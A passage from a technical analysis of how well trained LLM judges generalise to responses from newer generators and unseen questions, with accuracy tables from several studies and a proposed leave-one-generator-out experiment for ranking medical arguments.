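Write $A_e(J_t)$ for the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on responses from generators of type $t$ and tested on responses from type $e$, where each type is weak ($w$) or strong ($s$). Four of the paper's measures compare these accuracies on unseen questions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Future-proofing} &= A_s(J_w) - A_w(J_w)\\
\text{Refresh advantage} &= A_s(J_s) - A_s(J_w)\\
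\text{Backward compatibility} &= A_w(J_s) - A_w(J_w)\\
\text{Compatibility shift} &= A_w(J_s) - A_s(J_s)
\end{aligned}
$$

Future-proofing and compatibility shift compare one judge's results on two sets of responses, while refresh advantage and backward compatibility compare two judges on the same set. A fifth measure, question generalization, is a judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on new responses to questions it was trained on, with the type of generator unchanged.

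Here are the scores of the Ministral-8B judge trained with SFT+DPO on mathematics:

| Trained on | Tested on weak generators | Tested on strong generators |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generators | 56.72 | 53.26 |
| Strong generators | 58.82 | 60.86 |

The version of the judge trained on weak responses scored 56.72 on weak responses and 53.26 on strong ones, a future-proofing of −3.46. The version trained on strong responses scored 60.86 on strong responses, a refresh advantage of 7.60. It was also better on weak responses, scoring 58.82, which gives a backward compatibility of 2.10 and a compatibility shift of −2.04. The version trained on weak responses scored 61.39 on questions it had seen, compared with 56.72 on unseen ones, so its question generalization is −4.67.

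The table below gives the four generator measures for every mathematics judge, in percentage points.

| Judge | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
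| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Average | | −3.6 | 4.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and training on strong responses raised every judge's accuracy on them. On weak responses, the judges trained on strong responses scored at most 3.3 points lower than judges trained on weak ones, and three of the nine scored slightly higher. In their discussion, Singh and colleagues attribute a 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but in their raw scores Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO made that gain.

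### Harder items or unfamiliar generators?

The researchers interpret the negative future-proofing scores as a failure to generalize to new generators. But a judge's accuracy can also fall because strong generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, which would affect even an untrained judge.

The paper's appendix also gives the three models' scores before training. The untrained models also did worse on strong responses, by 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.7 for Ministral-8B and 2.7 for Mistral-24B. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6, so harder responses alone could explain the trained judges' average drop. The untrained models scored only 28 to 41%, not far above guessing, so their losses are only a rough guide to how much harder the responses were.

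*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about difficulty. Most of the team also worked on the shelf-life study. Fifteen general models, none trained as judges, decided whether single responses were correct on 12 sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When the generator was stronger, judges caught a smaller share of its wrong answers, evidently because its mistakes were more convincing, and identified only a slightly larger share of its right answers.

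Refresh advantage is better evidence of generator shift because it compares both judges on the same test. But strong responses might also be better training material in general. Backward compatibility helps distinguish these explanations. If strong responses are better training material, the judge should gain about as much on weak responses as on strong ones. If familiarity with the generators is the only cause, it should gain on strong responses and lose about as much on weak ones.

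One can estimate both effects from the published scores, though the researchers do not do so:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{familiarity} &= \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{refresh advantage} - \text{backward compatibility})\\
\text{better material} &= \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{refresh advantage} + \text{backward compatibility})
\end{aligned}
$$

For the Ministral-8B judge above, familiarity accounts for (7.60 − 2.10)/2 = 2.75 points and better material for 4.85, so most of the study's largest gain came from a better judge overall. For Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO, familiarity accounts for more of the gain (4.4 points) than better material does (1.5 points).

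Familiarity accounted for an average of 2.6 points across the nine mathematics judges, and better material for 1.5. The familiarity effect was positive for every judge, ranging from 1.1 to 4.4 points. Generator shift therefore seems to be real but smaller than the headline gains suggest. The estimate for any single judge is uncertain because the researchers report only one score for each, and results can vary between training runs.

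The experiment may also understate the effect of an entirely new model. Each judge's strong generators came from the same three families as its weak ones. The Ministral-8B judge, for example, trained on responses from Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 and then judged responses from Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. A generator from a different company might produce responses less like those in the training data.

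### Smaller effects on general knowledge

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro with the two Mistral models. Judges trained on weak responses lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, while the untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. The refresh advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. On weak responses, judges trained on strong ones did about as well as those trained on weak ones, or better, so the familiarity effect averaged about one point.

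The researchers suggest that generator shift matters less for questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. This is plausible, but the judges also trained on only 10,000 pairs instead of 70,000, so they may have adapted less to particular generators. Training the mathematics judges on 10,000 pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the subject.

A medical exam requires both knowledge and reasoning, so either dataset could be the better guide. The medical judges also had only about 400 training questions, far fewer than either group here.

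### Updating an old judge

A team could train its existing judge further on new responses instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this on mathematics with DPO, training judges that had learned from weak responses for one pass through the strong ones. The table shows consistent accuracy on strong responses.

| Judge | Weak responses only | Weak, then strong | Strong responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
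| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Continued training clearly helped only the Llama judge. Judges trained from scratch were 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead of the updated judges, although the researchers conclude that continued training largely removes the benefit of training from scratch. The near-zero values in their chart are the updated judges' gains over the old ones, so the update achieved little.

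Future-proofing improved for all three updated judges, but a judge can score better on it by becoming less accurate on weak responses. Ministral-8B's accuracy gap between weak and strong responses shrank from 1.6 to 0.4 points because its accuracy on weak responses fell while its accuracy on strong ones stayed the same.

Continued training might work better if it lasted longer, since the judges trained from scratch had three passes through the data. The results also depend on the DPO parameter that limits how far a judge moves from its starting point. With a lower value, the Llama judge gained 4.5 points on strong responses, but the other two judges became worse than before the update.

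### New questions can cost more than new generators

Accuracy also fell on questions that were not in the judge's training data. On mathematics, it fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, usually by 2 to 6 points. Mistral-24B trained with SFT+DPO on strong responses had the largest drop, from 81.3% on new responses to familiar questions to 71.1% on responses to unfamiliar questions. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets of questions, so the unfamiliar questions were probably not much harder. On MMLU-Pro, every judge's accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

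Singh and colleagues point out that training a judge on the questions it will evaluate can improve it considerably. Doing this would harm a proxy-task judge, which learns to answer the questions and so could memorize the answers and score every generator near 100%. Researchers who add a generator later therefore need test questions that the judge has never seen.

### When more than the generator changes

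In practice, the questions, the grading instructions and the generators often change together. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) ran four published judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J learned to compare two responses. Prometheus learned to grade one, so for pairs the researchers had it grade both responses. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference.

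| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 66.9 |

On their own tests, the three pairwise judges were 2 to 7 points behind GPT-4. The gap was usually larger on other tests, and on MT-Bench, which uses conversations with several turns, all four judges were at least 11 points behind. GPT-4 probably had an advantage on JudgeLM's test because it supplied the reference verdicts, but it also led on PandaLM's and Auto-J's tests, where people supplied them.

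On its own grading test, Prometheus beat GPT-4. Its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4 and 0.40 to 0.61 for the other three judges.

The judges did worst when a wrong response looked better than the right one. On four sets of such pairs, their accuracy was between 16.5% and 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J and Prometheus to check for false claims, the two judges did no better than with their original prompts.

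The researchers argue that training had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. To support this, they trained an encoder, DeBERTa, on the same data as language models about 20 times its size. On JudgeLM's test, it scored 81.3%, compared with 82.4% for the larger model that wrote out its verdict. On Auto-J's test, it scored 31.7%, compared with the larger model's 47.6%. The researchers think this may be because many of those texts exceeded DeBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. EriBERTa, the medical encoder, has the same limit, so a new generator that writes longer arguments could be at a disadvantage.

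These results are a warning about using a judge outside its training domain, but they cannot show how much of the loss comes from new generators. GPT-4 was also much more capable than the models the judges started from. J1 and EvalPlanner, which started from a stronger model, improved on several tests that differed from their training data, so training doesn't always make a judge this narrow.

### What carries over to ranking arguments

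A loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If a judge loses four points on every new generator, the new generators stay in the same order but all drop relative to the ones it trained on. In the medical study's exam task, the LLM-trained judge put OpenBioLLM only 1.9 points above Llama 3. A familiarity effect of 2.6 points would be enough to reverse their order if only one of them were new, but it wouldn't erase GPT-4o's 12-point lead.

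We can learn little from Singh and colleagues' results about whether a judge is biased towards one generator, because both responses in each pair came from the same generator. A judge that always preferred Gemma's style to Qwen's would get the same score in their experiment as a judge with no such preference. That bias could change the order when researchers rank generators.

Their task also has a clear right answer, so a judge can find the better response by solving the problem and checking the final answers, without assessing the reasoning. Two medical explanations can both support the right diagnosis and still differ in quality, but this experiment has no comparisons of that kind.

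If a generator's wrong argument convinces a proxy-task judge, the judge chooses the wrong option and the generator loses the point. A judge that marks responses as right or wrong would instead give a strong generator too much credit if it missed that generator's errors. In the earlier example, a generator that supported the correct option 90% of the time scored 0.78. If its wrong arguments became so persuasive that the judge chose correctly after reading only 5% of them, rather than 15%, the score would fall to 0.77. The effect is small because a strong generator rarely supports a wrong option.

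*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prompted judges on texts closer to arguments, using pairs of short explanations, some for questions from US medical exams. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation and a version with a planted error, such as a false fact, a reversed inference or a missing qualification. When a second model wrote the texts, the judges' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed similar. The rank correlation was at least 0.84 on four of the eight conditions measured. None of the judges had trained on either model's text for this task, so the change in accuracy probably reflects how hard the errors were to find.

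Accuracy also depended on the type of error. On a difficult subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall but did 11 points better on omissions. A judge that did well on older generators' false statements could therefore miss the flaws of a new generator that mainly leaves out important qualifications. Li and colleagues ranked judges rather than generators, so their results don't show how a new generator would rank.

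### Leaving one generator out

No 2026 study of arguments or explanations appears to have left one generator out of a proxy-task judge's training and then checked whether the judge still ranks that generator as experts do. The closest studies test only parts of the problem.

*SciGen-Verifier* (2026) tests whether a judge favours outputs from its own family of models. It reports that a prompted judge agreed with experts on 94.3% of outputs from the Seed family and 94.8% of other models' outputs. This check is useful, but the sample had only 300 outputs, and the researchers used as their reference only those on which all three experts agreed. It could have missed a bias of several points, especially on less obvious cases. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) holds out whole datasets rather than generators. Its system, which chooses which judges to trust for each item, matched human ratings best on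 all three held-out sets of search-based answers.

For medical arguments, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Several generators write arguments for the training and test questions, and physicians rank the arguments for some of the test questions.
2. Researchers train one judge on arguments from all the generators.
3. For each generator, they train another judge without its arguments, adding more from the others so that the amount of training data stays the same.
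4. They use both judges to score every generator on the test questions, then compare the excluded generator's place with the physicians' ranking.

Let $S(h)$ be generator $h$'s score from the judge trained on all $k$ generators, and $S_{-g}(h)$ its score from the judge trained without generator $g$. The cost of being unfamiliar is then

$$\text{shift}(g) = \big[S(g) - S_{-g}(g)\big] - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{h \neq g}\big[S(h) - S_{-g}(h)\big]$$

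The subtraction corrects for one judge being better than the other overall. Suppose leaving out GPT-4o lowers its score from 79 to 75, while OpenBioLLM's score rises from 67 to 68 and Llama 3's from 65 to 66. The shift is 4 − (−1) = 5 points, although GPT-4o still ranks first. Every judge evaluates the same arguments, so harder arguments can't cause the difference.

Leaving out a single model may not show how a judge handles new generators if a closely related model stays in the training data. For this reason, *LLMTrace* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports experiments that exclude whole model families from training. The detector's F1 fell by less than 1.5% on those families. This is encouraging, but a detector can rely on features that most machine text shares, while a judge has to tell good machine text from bad.

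OpenBioLLM is derived from Meta's Llama 3, so excluding only one of them from the judge's training data would be a weak test. The medical team could start with its existing data by training the judge without arguments from GPT-4o, the only generator from another family. This would show whether GPT-4o's first place depends on the judge having trained on its arguments. The expert-trained judge also ranked GPT-4o first without having trained on any of them, which suggests that it doesn't. To learn whether the method works for new generators in general, the team would need generators from more model families.

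The excluded generator's rank alone would be a poor measure of success, because a random ranking of four generators puts it in the right place a quarter of the time. Even nine systems may be too few to find the cause of a disagreement. Han and Kim compared each of their judges with a simulated judge that made about as many errors but spread them at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that the simulation produced, so tau was not enough to tell whether the errors favoured particular systems. The shift in scores would be more informative, and it can be measured without expert rankings.

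Detecting a small shift would take many more questions than the 119 in the medical exam test. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, the standard error of the change in a generator's score is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. To detect a shift of 2.6 points, the standard error would need to be about half that, which requires roughly 1,200 questions.

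Researchers would also have to train each judge many times. With GPT-4o's arguments, the scores of three medical judges trained on the same mixture had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If that is typical, reducing this source of error to the same level would take about 35 runs of each judge. That is practical with a small encoder, and more training questions would probably make the runs more consistent.
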